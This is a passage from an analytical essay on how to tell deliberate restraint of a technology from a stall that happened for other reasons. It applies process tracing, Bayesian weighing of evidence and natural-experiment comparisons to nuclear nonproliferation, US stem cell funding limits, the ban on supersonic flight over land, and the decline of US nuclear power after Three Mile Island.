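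Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that the commitment made a difference. Matching accounts only for measured characteristics, so it could miss the hidden reasons that worried von Stein. Her model can include them, but only by making assumptions about how they work that nobody can check directly. The case also concerns money, where a government can reverse its policy fairly quickly. It shows how large the screening effect could be, but is little help in estimating how large it is for weapons.

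The NPT shows signs of screening in its early years. Miller notes in the roundtable that most of the countries that worried others, including West Germany, Japan, Brazil and South Africa, did not ratify it at first. Anyone who judged the treaty by counting early members without a bomb would therefore have credited it for the behaviour of many countries that had no plans to build one.

In Miller's statistical model, ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States are each associated with a lower chance of pursuing the bomb. The ratification result is harder to interpret because a government can ratify in the year it loses interest in the bomb, so ratification may reflect a decision it has already made. A government can't change its trade and alliances as quickly, so dependence is somewhat better, though still imperfect, evidence of cause and effect.

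A treaty that attracts only countries that would have held back anyway may still restrain others. Suppose a country that doesn't want the bomb joins a treaty and accepts inspections. The inspections show its neighbour, which had been thinking of building a bomb out of fear, that it doesn't need one. The treaty has restrained the neighbour without changing what the member does. But if the neighbour never signs, a comparison of members with non-members will show that both held back, and the treaty will seem to have had no effect.

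## How to tell restraint from a stall

Comparing many countries, as Miller did with nuclear weapons, can show that restraint occurred somewhere in a group without showing where. To reach a verdict on one technology, a researcher has to study that case closely, preferably in an order that leaves little room for hindsight:

1. Choose a measure of progress, and take the expected path from forecasts made at the time.
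2. List the rival causes of the slowdown.
3. Check whether the slowdown began before the restriction.
4. Compare places that had the restriction with places that didn't.
5. Look for displacement, the movement of restricted work to another country, organisation or method.
6. Read the records of the decision.
7. See what happens when the restriction ends.

### The expected path and the rival causes

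A technology can slow down by one measure but not by another, so the researcher should choose a measure before looking at the data. Otherwise, with enough measures to choose from, they can find one that levels off at a time that suits their argument.

The expected path should come from forecasts written before the outcome, including those of sceptics. By Herbert York's forecast, for example, the nuclear-powered bomber wasn't late when Kennedy cancelled it. If a technology falls short of even the cautious forecasts, the shortfall needs explaining. We can't tell the cause from the shortfall alone, though, and the forecasters may just have been too hopeful, as Kahn and Wiener were about most of the technologies they listed.

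To test whether restraint stopped a technology, we need to compare it with specific rival causes. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) illustrates this with a murder in which police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If A is innocent, the glove is surprising when the killer was a stranger, but not very surprising when the killer was A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. "A didn't do it" is therefore too vague to test. "Restraint didn't stop it" is just as vague, because it covers a machine that never worked, a machine nobody would pay for and a badly run project, which would all leave different evidence.

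Several causes may also have worked together, so the list can include combinations, such as mostly safety and partly cost. The list will leave out any cause that nobody has thought of. If one turns up later, Fairfield and Charman recommend adding it and starting the analysis again.

### When the slowdown began

A restriction may worsen a slowdown that came before it, but it can't have started the slowdown unless people saw the restriction coming. If investors leave a field because they expect a ban, progress will slow before the law changes, and the expected ban will be the cause. A researcher should therefore find out when a restriction was first credibly threatened as well as when it took effect.

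A decline can also cause a restriction, since legislators find it easier to ban something that is already failing and has few defenders. To avoid both problems, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) recommends studying restrictions that took people by surprise. A slowdown that starts just after a surprise restriction is better evidence of restraint, but something else may have happened at the same time. The American stem cell policy studied in the paper came a month before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

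### Comparing places

Comparison helps separate a restriction's effects from those of other events that happened at the same time. If only one country had the restriction, an event that affected every country can't explain why that one fell behind. Furman and colleagues set three requirements for the comparison group: the restriction must not have affected it, it must have resembled the restricted group beforehand, and there must be good reason to think the two would have continued on similar paths without the restriction.

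Displacement can violate the first requirement. Suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year, and a restriction moves 20 of the American papers abroad. The Americans now publish 80 papers and the foreigners 120. American output is a third below foreign output, although it fell by only 20% and the world total didn't change. To measure how much work a restriction prevented, researchers have to count what appeared elsewhere.

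A natural experiment is a comparison made possible when a rule affects some groups and spares similar ones. The best one concerns human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. A laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroys embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, published guidelines that would have allowed it to pay for work on existing cell lines, and it invited proposals. The new Bush administration put the proposals on hold. On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that the government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed. States and private donors could still fund research on any cell lines.

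The policy was limited restraint. Scientists wanted to do the work and knew how, and the government withheld money for ethical reasons. But the policy also provided the first federal grants for research on these cells, since none had gone out before 2001. It was a restriction compared with what scientists had come to expect. Many of them wanted new cell lines because mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones.

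### What the stem cell limits did

Furman and colleagues took 16 landmark papers on human embryonic stem cells, all from an NIH report published two months before the announcement. They counted the later papers that cited these 16 in each year from 1996 to 2007, separating those whose main contact author worked in the United States from the rest. They did the same for 51 landmark papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001, and few laboratories could easily switch between them.

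The study therefore measures how far American stem cell work fell behind foreign stem cell work, then subtracts any similar change in RNAi. Science was spreading to other countries anyway, and the subtraction keeps that trend from looking like an effect of the policy.

The paper repeats the analysis with two other comparison groups. The first is articles printed next to the stem cell papers in the same journals. The second is research on adult and animal stem cells, which the paper describes as a poor choice because frustrated scientists could switch to it.

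| Shortfall in American stem cell output | Compared with RNAi | Compared with neighbouring articles | Compared with other stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 37% | 28% (not significant) |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 23% | None |

The gap was widest in 2003, when American output was 40% of the level that the RNAi comparison predicted. By 2007 output had risen to 79% of the predicted level. Furman and colleagues describe the remaining gap as statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is true, but the margin of error runs from about half the predicted level to a fifth above it. American research had clearly improved by then, though it may not have recovered fully.

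A project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced in August 2001 can't explain much of that year's drop in papers. The paper attributes the drop to uncertainty after the election, and acknowledges that this uncertainty, not the policy itself, may have discouraged research in the early 2000s. The figures for earlier years mostly suggest that American research wasn't already falling behind. Output was about 36% below the predicted level in 1999, a difference that was only marginally significant, and the gap had shrunk to 11% by 2000.

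### Where the work went

Private money was one of two ways American scientists got around the limits. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists with federal grants had to keep separate laboratories for the unapproved cells, which rich universities could afford more easily. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part.

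The other way was to work with foreign researchers. Mixed American and foreign teams published fewer papers in 2001, but the policy had no apparent effect on their output after that, while the output of all-American teams fell further.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found more evidence of displacement. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and sorted countries by how strict their rules were. American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in strict ones. In RNAi and other stem cell research, the ratio was only 1.5. People working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. Work also moved within the United States. State governments provided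 $250 million in 2007, and research became concentrated in the states that paid, above all California.

Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant overall effect on American research. The United States produced 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as its share of RNAi papers. The earlier study covered a different period, so the two findings may not conflict. By Vakili and colleagues' count, scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, about 2% of the total. Even if American work had stopped in the worst years, the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed.

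That small number also means that most of the 442 American papers Furman and colleagues counted in the earlier study can't have been experiments on human embryonic stem cells. They counted papers that had cited the landmark articles by the end of 2001, including those that only discussed the discoveries, so the percentages are an uncertain measure of how far laboratory work fell.

The policy probably reduced the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American scientists lost ground in deriving new cell lines compared with their other work on the cells. But the loss was only about 6%, in a branch that produced fewer than a tenth of the papers.

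Stricter rules seem to have had more effect. Countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan, most of which made some of this research illegal, produced 25% of RNAi papers but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells. The laws may not explain the whole difference, since countries may have chosen strict rules because their scientists or voters already disliked the research. Still, the difference suggests that the American limits had a short and partial effect because they left so much other funding available, and that a ban could work differently.

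### Process tracing

Comparisons like this need many observations, and most technologies offer only one or two. For a single case, a researcher can use process tracing, testing rival explanations against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests that differ in how much a pass or a failure should change the researcher's mind.

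A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain under consideration. For example, if the AEC's refusal to allow test flights was enough to end the nuclear bomber, the programme should have wound down soon afterwards. It went on for more than two years, so that explanation fails. A quick end would not have proved the explanation, because the programme could have wound down for other reasons.

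Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one doesn't rule it out. Suppose a historian finds a private note by an official with the power to approve a project. The official writes that the machine works and the customer wants it, but the risk to the public is too great. The note would be very hard to explain if the project had merely stalled. Not finding a note would mean little, because officials don't write everything down and records get lost.

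Straw-in-the-wind tests are weaker and only make an explanation somewhat more or less plausible. Protests against a machine are usually evidence of this kind, though several such clues together can make a good case. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Collier notes that a single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, but a combination sometimes can.

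The kind of test a clue provides depends on what the researcher assumes. Collier's example comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone has apparently killed a racehorse trainer with a savage blow, and one suspect is a timid man. If timid men never commit savage murders, he fails a hoop test and is innocent, but if they only seldom do, his timidity is a straw in the wind, which makes his guilt less likely without ruling it out. Likewise, Kennedy's budget message doesn't mention radiation, but that rules out a fear of crashes only if we assume he would have mentioned such a fear there.

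Process tracing also requires careful description. Collier's example is Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. She argues that horror at the first bombings grew into a taboo that policymakers came to accept. Before she could test whether the taboo influenced them, she had to establish that people were horrified, how widespread the horror was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Only then could she compare the taboo with rival explanations, such as fear of retaliation or the bomb's lack of military usefulness.

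Records are the best evidence of motive, but even a sincere motive may have made no difference. Officials can reject a machine on ethical grounds when it would never have worked, and the minutes of their meeting will look much the same as if they had rejected one that would. Public statements are even less reliable, because a government may present a failure as a principled decision, or blame the budget to avoid admitting that its project was dangerous.

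### Weighing the evidence

Different steps in the procedure often point in different directions. Bayes' rule provides a way to combine them. For two rival explanations, it can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under restraint ÷ probability of the evidence under a stall)

The two probabilities on the right are known as likelihoods. Each is the chance of finding the evidence if that explanation were true.

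A researcher studying a technology that never arrived might start by treating restraint and a stall as equally likely. She then learns that the decline began before the restriction, which has a probability of 0.2 under restraint and 0.8 under a stall. Later, she finds minutes showing that officials gave up a project they thought workable. The probability of finding such minutes is 0.5 under restraint and 0.05 under a stall.

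| Evidence | Likelihood under restraint | Likelihood under a stall | Ratio | Odds of restraint | Probability of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Decline came first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Minutes | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

The minutes are stronger evidence than the dates because they are ten times as likely under restraint as under a stall, while the dates are only four times as likely under a stall as under restraint.

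Multiplying the ratios assumes that, under either explanation, the early decline makes the minutes neither more nor less likely. That could easily be false. Officials whose project was already failing might want a noble reason to close it, and so record that it worked but was too dangerous. If that raised the likelihood of the minutes under a stall from 0.05 to 0.25, their ratio would be 2, and the final probability of restraint would be 33%.

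Fairfield and Charman therefore advise judging each new clue in light of those already counted. This matters most when sources copy one another. Suppose an official at the meeting later told the same story in a memoir. Counting the memoir as another ratio of 10 would raise the probability of restraint to 96%. But if the official relied only on the minutes, the memoir adds almost nothing.

The example also treats "a stall" as one explanation, which is the vagueness that Fairfield and Charman warn against. The minutes are strong evidence that the project was workable, but it may still have had no buyers. We can split the stall into technical failure and weak demand, and give restraint and these two explanations equal prior probabilities. The early decline has a likelihood of 0.8 under both kinds of stall. The minutes still have a likelihood of 0.05 under technical failure, but suppose they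 have a likelihood of 0.4 under weak demand. The probability of restraint is then only 22%, compared with 9% for technical failure and 70% for weak demand. To support restraint, the researcher needs evidence that someone would have paid for the technology.

Nobody can measure these likelihoods, and Fairfield and Charman concede that any numbers for evidence of this kind are partly arbitrary. The starting odds are just as debatable. A reader who thinks stalls are four times as common as restraint would put the probability of restraint in the original example at 38% instead of 71%. One solution is to publish the ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. The arithmetic is most useful for locating disagreements. Two historians who reach opposite verdicts may find that they disagree only about how often officials tell the truth in meeting minutes.

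### When a restriction ends

Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from AI Impacts, suggests that lifting a restriction is a much weaker test for telling restraint from a stall than it looks. The reasoning behind the test is that progress should take off once the restriction ends if restraint was holding the technology back, and that little should happen if the technology had stalled.

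Heninger wanted to know whether AI would leap ahead after a temporary ban, since computer chips would have kept improving during it. He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside cause, such as a law or a war, paused a steady trend and catch-up growth then brought the technology back towards it. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war. Private buyers couldn't easily buy the engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite reach the old trend.

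He found no other case of faster growth after an outside pause. American Prohibition (1920–1933) might have produced one, because manufacturing improved greatly in those years and producers in other countries kept making alcohol. He couldn't find price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger offers several reasons, which he calls speculative. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors move their money elsewhere and may fear that the ban will return. Students choose other careers, and experienced people leave the field. Suppliers that have lost a major customer for a component may stop improving it.

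He doesn't report how many of the graphs contained an outside pause, so we can't use his search to estimate how often catch-up growth follows one. But he found that catch-up growth is hard to find, and that alone weakens the test. If technologies fail to catch up 90% of the time after restraint and 97% of the time after a stall, the likelihood ratio is 0.93, and a failure to catch up should hardly change anyone's mind about which one occurred.

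Catching up after a pause isn't conclusive evidence of restraint either. The capacity of optical cables paused and then rose rapidly back to its old trend, without any ban. The next generation of cables needed three improvements at once, which delayed it and then made the advance unusually large.

Checking whether progress resumes at all, even at an ordinary pace, is more informative. Heninger expects that it often would, at a similar or slower rate than before. But this test can also mislead. Most of the recovery from the stem cell limits came by 2007, two years before the government lifted them. A researcher who looked only for a change after 2009 might see none and wrongly conclude that the limits had never mattered.

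### Supersonic passenger flight

Supersonic airliners are a current example. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the next year President Kennedy committed the United States to a larger and faster rival, the Supersonic Transport (SST). An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. For six months in 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that residents filed more than 5,000 damage claims, and that the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%.

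In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded a group to stop the SST. Environmentalists joined, as did economists who doubted the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Congress ended the funding in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

The 1973 ban can't have ended the SST, because Congress had already done so, though the prospect of a ban may have made the aircraft look like a worse investment. It is harder to separate restraint from economics in Congress's own decision. Anger over damage claims turned Senator Mike Monroney, a strong supporter of aviation, against the project, which is evidence of restraint. But Congress only withdrew a subsidy, and if the economists were right, the aircraft would have lost money anyway.

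The FAA's motive is clearer. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to replace its ban on supersonic flight over land, recounts that in 1973 the FAA wanted to protect the public from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. Researchers hadn't been able to identify a level of boom that people would accept. The ban was therefore a decision about risk to others, but that doesn't show that it kept supersonic airliners from spreading.

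The ban didn't apply over the oceans, so routes there offer a comparison. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly over water, but only two airlines flew it, both state-owned at the start, and nobody built a successor. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* points out that the Atlantic routes never needed the ban lifted, which is strong evidence that the ban wasn't the only obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because the ban also affected the ocean routes. A manufacturer must pay to develop an aircraft however few it sells, so closing routes across the United States shrank the market and made the ocean routes harder to serve profitably. Concorde also isn't an example of displacement, since Britain and France began it nine years before Congress stopped the SST.

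The reversal began on 6 June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and gave it until June 2027 to finish the noise standards. The order did not itself lift the ban, although some accounts, including the Adam Smith Institute's, treat it as having done so. The FAA announced a proposed rule on 30 June 2026 and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, issued it for public comment on 2 July. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the agency also said it planned to propose a second rule later in the year.

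When the new rule takes effect, it won't restore the conditions of 1972, because it would still bar Concorde from flying supersonically over land. The rule would allow such flights only if the boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science gives Concorde's boom as 0.014 pounds per square inch, or about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the proposed limit.

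The main company hoping to benefit is Boom Supersonic, an American start-up. Its small test aircraft first broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and a few weeks later it did so without an audible boom on the ground. Both flights came before the president's order, so the revival had already begun. The FAA also cites better technology and flying techniques as reasons to repeal the ban. If supersonic airliners return, it will be hard to credit the repeal alone, because the same advances will have helped both to bring back the aircraft and to end the ban.

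Boom's airliner, the Overture, is still far from carrying passengers. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large engine makers declined to join, so Boom is building its own engine. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that the engine's core first ran on 21 November 2026 and that Boom expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027. The core will first go into turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, a business that Boom hopes will pay for the airliner. The aircraft factory in North Carolina has been mostly idle since it was completed in 2024, according to UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*. Boom aims to start passenger service in 2029, but EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) quotes an interview in which Scott Kirby, the chief executive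 of United Airlines, a Boom customer, says "It's not going to happen in ’29".

If the Overture fails, that will be weak evidence that supersonic travel was never viable or that the ban made no difference. A single start-up that has to develop its own engine, after decades in which nobody built such airliners, is a poor guide to what Boeing might have done in the 1970s without the ban. If the Overture succeeds, the routes on which it makes money will be better evidence. Making money mainly over the oceans would suggest that better technology or stronger demand made the difference, since the ban never closed those routes. If it is profitable only because airlines can also fly it across the United States, the ban probably did much to keep supersonic airliners out of service.

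## A disputed case: nuclear power in the United States

On 28 March 1979, equipment failure and operator error caused a partial meltdown in Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), the accident injured nobody, and people nearby received less radiation on average than they get from natural sources in two days. But American regulators issued no permits for new reactors from 1980 until 2012. The common explanation is that the accident frightened the public, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with rules that made reactors too expensive, and the industry stopped building. If that is right, nuclear power is one of the largest cases of restraint on record. Heninger uses it as the main example of his 50-year pauses, though he blames regulation in general more than the accident.

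### Orders dried up first

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over in 1975, forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Heninger notes for AI Impacts that its actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, so the large shortfall needs an explanation.

The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman think that most of the explanation predates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40% of the reactors American utilities cancelled between 1960 and 2010 had been cancelled before the accident. Their earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?* (2011), adds that new orders had already become rare by then and that the last one came in 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every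 reactor they had ordered after 1973.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because a utility that ordered a reactor in 1974 and cancelled it in 1982 may have been reacting to the 1979 accident. The lack of new orders is stronger evidence, since a utility that decided against a reactor in 1977 did so before the accident.

Counting permits instead of orders makes the accident look more important. Regulators issued about 11 construction permits a year from the mid-1960s through the 1970s, with a peak of 23 in 1974, and none after 1979. But utilities order reactors before they get permission to build them, so the earlier drop in orders would soon have ended the permits anyway.

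Koomey and Hultman attribute much of the decline to slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Over ten years, a utility has to nearly double its supply if demand grows at 7% a year, but needs only about a third more at 3%. Many utilities expected fast growth to return and kept building. They normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the figure stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order more power plants of any kind.

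Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. At that rate a debt doubles in less than four years, which is ruinous for a project that may take ten years to earn anything (though high inflation made the real burden smaller). The peak came after the last reactor order, so it helps explain why utilities abandoned half-built reactors, but not why they had stopped ordering new ones.

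### Regulation was growing too

The timing weakens the argument that the accident caused the industry's decline, but regulation could still be a cause, because safety rules and public opposition had been growing for years. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s. Opponents legally challenged 73% of the licence applications that utilities filed between 1970 and 1972, according to *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The paper blames the decline mainly on regulation.

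Korzekwa argues in AI Impacts' overview of its case studies that reactors were getting cheaper as builders gained experience until about 1970, when regulation and opposition reversed the trend. Heninger reports in a case study for AI Impacts that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. He thinks changing the rules during construction was particularly damaging.

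Heninger is unsure why the rules became so strict. The NRC may have had no incentive to help anyone build reactors, or activists may have used regulation to slow construction. He says finding out would require evidence about the motives of individual regulators in the 1960s and 1970s.

Koomey and Hultman object that such a serious accident justified some tightening of the rules, so part of the added cost paid for making reactors safe. Their objection matters more for judging whether the rules were wise than for deciding whether they count as restraint, because a government that slows a technology over its risks is restraining it even if the risks are real.

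Whether utilities would have wanted reactors under looser rules is less certain. Heninger estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of its electricity generation from coal to nuclear power. He assumes a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, based partly on South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American ones. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing directly. Cleaner air and a cooler climate would bring large further benefits, but a utility can't charge its customers for those.

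### Two hundred missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex defend the common story with an estimate of what would have happened without the accident. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for the United States out of other countries. Each country gets a weight, and the researchers choose the weights so that the combined number of reactors follows the American number as closely as possible before 1979. The estimated effect in a later year is

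effect = actual American reactors − (weight₁ × reactors in country 1 + weight₂ × reactors in country 2 + …)

| Year | Actual United States | Synthetic United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

By 2020 the gap was 188 reactors, which Poberejsky and Gex round to 200 and attribute to the accident.

The two series match well in 1980 but badly in 1970. Between those years, the synthetic country gained 67 reactors and the United States gained 41, so the synthetic country was already adding about 2.6 more reactors a year. If that difference had continued for the next 40 years, it would have produced a gap of about 100 reactors even without an accident. This projection is crude, but the resulting gap is more than half of the supposed effect.

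The choice of countries also makes a large estimate more likely. Poberejsky and Gex argue that Belgium, Spain and Sweden would contaminate the comparison because they also tightened their rules and cut back construction. Excluding them is reasonable if they were reacting to Three Mile Island, but leaving out countries because they slowed down also removes evidence of how often nuclear programmes slow down for other reasons. The countries they consider most suitable include France, Japan and the Soviet Union. In France and the Soviet Union, the state could keep ordering reactors when a private American utility would have stopped.

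Even with a better match, the estimated effect of the accident would include the effects of everything else that set the United States apart after 1979, including the spare capacity and a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent companies. Under the new system, investors had to bear a plant's cost overruns, which utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

Poberejsky and Gex also conclude that the accident stifled innovation. They counted patents in several branches of nuclear technology and found that those in one branch, "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", fell from about 250 a year to around 30 in 1980. Using the other branches as a synthetic control, they estimate that there would have been about 350 more patents without the accident. From the historical relationship between patents and reactor size, they estimate that with those patents, new reactors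 would now produce about 4,000 megawatts each, instead of 1,250.

But this branch covers devices such as batteries that run on radioactive isotopes. Its official definition, USPTO's *Obtaining Energy from Radioactive Sources* (2025), explicitly excludes fission reactors, which have their own branch. Poberejsky and Gex report no comparable collapse in patents for reactors or nuclear power plants. The collapse they found around 1979 was in patents for isotope batteries and related devices, so it does little to explain why utilities stopped building reactors and gives no good reason to expect reactors three times as powerful.

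Their figures on research spending are more relevant. US government spending on nuclear energy research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion in the late 1990s, at 2022 prices. Funding for fusion, a different technology not involved in the accident, also fell, by 75%, so some of the decline probably reflected a general loss of interest in energy research.

### Where the extra money went

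A breakdown of construction costs gives a better idea of what regulation did. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four standard designs that American utilities built most often, the first plant was the cheapest. This is a problem for Korzekwa's argument, because American builders' costs kept rising even as they gained plenty of experience. He could reply that changing rules prevented them from using what they had learned.

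The study divided the rise in cost of one common Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, made up 72% of the increase. Extra concrete and steel contributed less. According to an Oak Ridge estimate cited by the think tank IFP, the volume of materials in a plant generally rose by 25–50% between the early 1970s and 1980, far too little to explain the higher costs.

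One would expect changing rules to raise indirect costs, because engineers have to redraw plans and supervisors have to document more of the work. A government database from 1988 lists the proliferation of safety rules as a cause, along with designs that weren't ready when construction began, rigid quality checks and low morale. These causes are hard to separate. Koomey and Hultman note that some builders started with as little as 10% of the design complete, which made any later change more expensive.

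Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on the site. This figure shouldn't be applied to whole plants, because the building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. It also leaves out some effects of regulation on the building itself. The researchers counted some of the work slowed by new quality standards under research and development, and they acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate safety motives from others in that category.

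The same study contains some of the best evidence that the accident mattered. Between 1979 and 1980, the amount of steel and concrete that nuclear construction workers installed per hour dropped suddenly. Productivity was falling throughout American construction, but it fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites. Safety rules can't explain all of the decline. In one survey of six nuclear sites, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time.

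### France, South Korea and China

France shows that a country could keep building reactors through the 1970s and 1980s. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced a huge nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and reactors now produce about 70% of the country's electricity. Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) attributes the programme's success to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, France built its 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, while American plants of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200.

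Even so, Grubler found that French construction costs rose substantially. Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures the French audit office had since published and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the rise. They found that builders learned from experience as long as they kept building reactors of the same size and type, but that costs went up when France moved to larger and more complicated ones.

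Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. If American costs would have doubled anyway, as French costs did, conditions specific to the United States raised them by a further factor of about five. Those conditions include regulation, but also private finance and an industry split among many utilities, which often built different designs.

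France is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the demand explanation, since the oil shocks hit it too. But the French government wanted reactors because the country had no oil, whereas American utilities could burn coal. The French government could also order reactors whether or not they were the cheapest option.

Most early studies of nuclear costs covered only France and the United States. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. They found that trends varied greatly between countries and periods. South Korea's costs didn't rise as American costs had, which counts against the idea that reactors inevitably become more expensive.

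The study used overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, as if the plant were built in one night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that this leaves out a real expense and allege that the study's data were chosen selectively. The omission of interest matters for the American case because, if a new rule delays a plant by three years, much of the added cost is interest. Overnight costs can therefore understate the effect of regulation, and they also understate the effect of high interest rates.

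In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. Liu and colleagues credit Chinese-made components, steady regulation, cheap loans and a growing electricity market. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, China adopted more advanced safety features without a large rise in costs, which suggests that unpredictable rules may do more harm than strict ones. But the Chinese state owns the builders, sets the electricity price and provides the loans, so a comparison with the United States cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Liu and colleagues also drew on public sources, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified costs from China and South Korea are scarce.

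### What each cause can explain

The accident most clearly affected reactors already under construction. Of the 94 under construction in March 1979, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Poberejsky and Gex point out that utilities had cancelled only three reactors during construction before the accident, then cancelled 32 between 1980 and 1984. Most of the earlier cancellations that Koomey and Hultman count must therefore have been of reactors that utilities had not started building, which are much cheaper to abandon.

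Koomey and Hultman's own data also suggest that the accident caused delays. The fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years, while the fastest begun in 1973 or 1974 took considerably longer. Those later plants may have been just far enough along by 1979 for new rules to force builders to redo a lot of work.

The accident caused at most 42 cancellations of half-built reactors, and probably far fewer. Interest rates and spare capacity were also very high in the early 1980s, and some projects had problems of their own. The Washington Public Power Supply System, for example, tried to build five plants on three sites using three different reactor designs, and its default was one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

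The Three Mile Island accident explains much less about why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* reports that delays and costs soared after the accident and says the country stopped building nuclear plants as a result, but orders had stopped the year before. The main possible explanations for the collapse in orders between 1974 and 1978 are weaker demand and rising costs, including those caused by earlier regulation.

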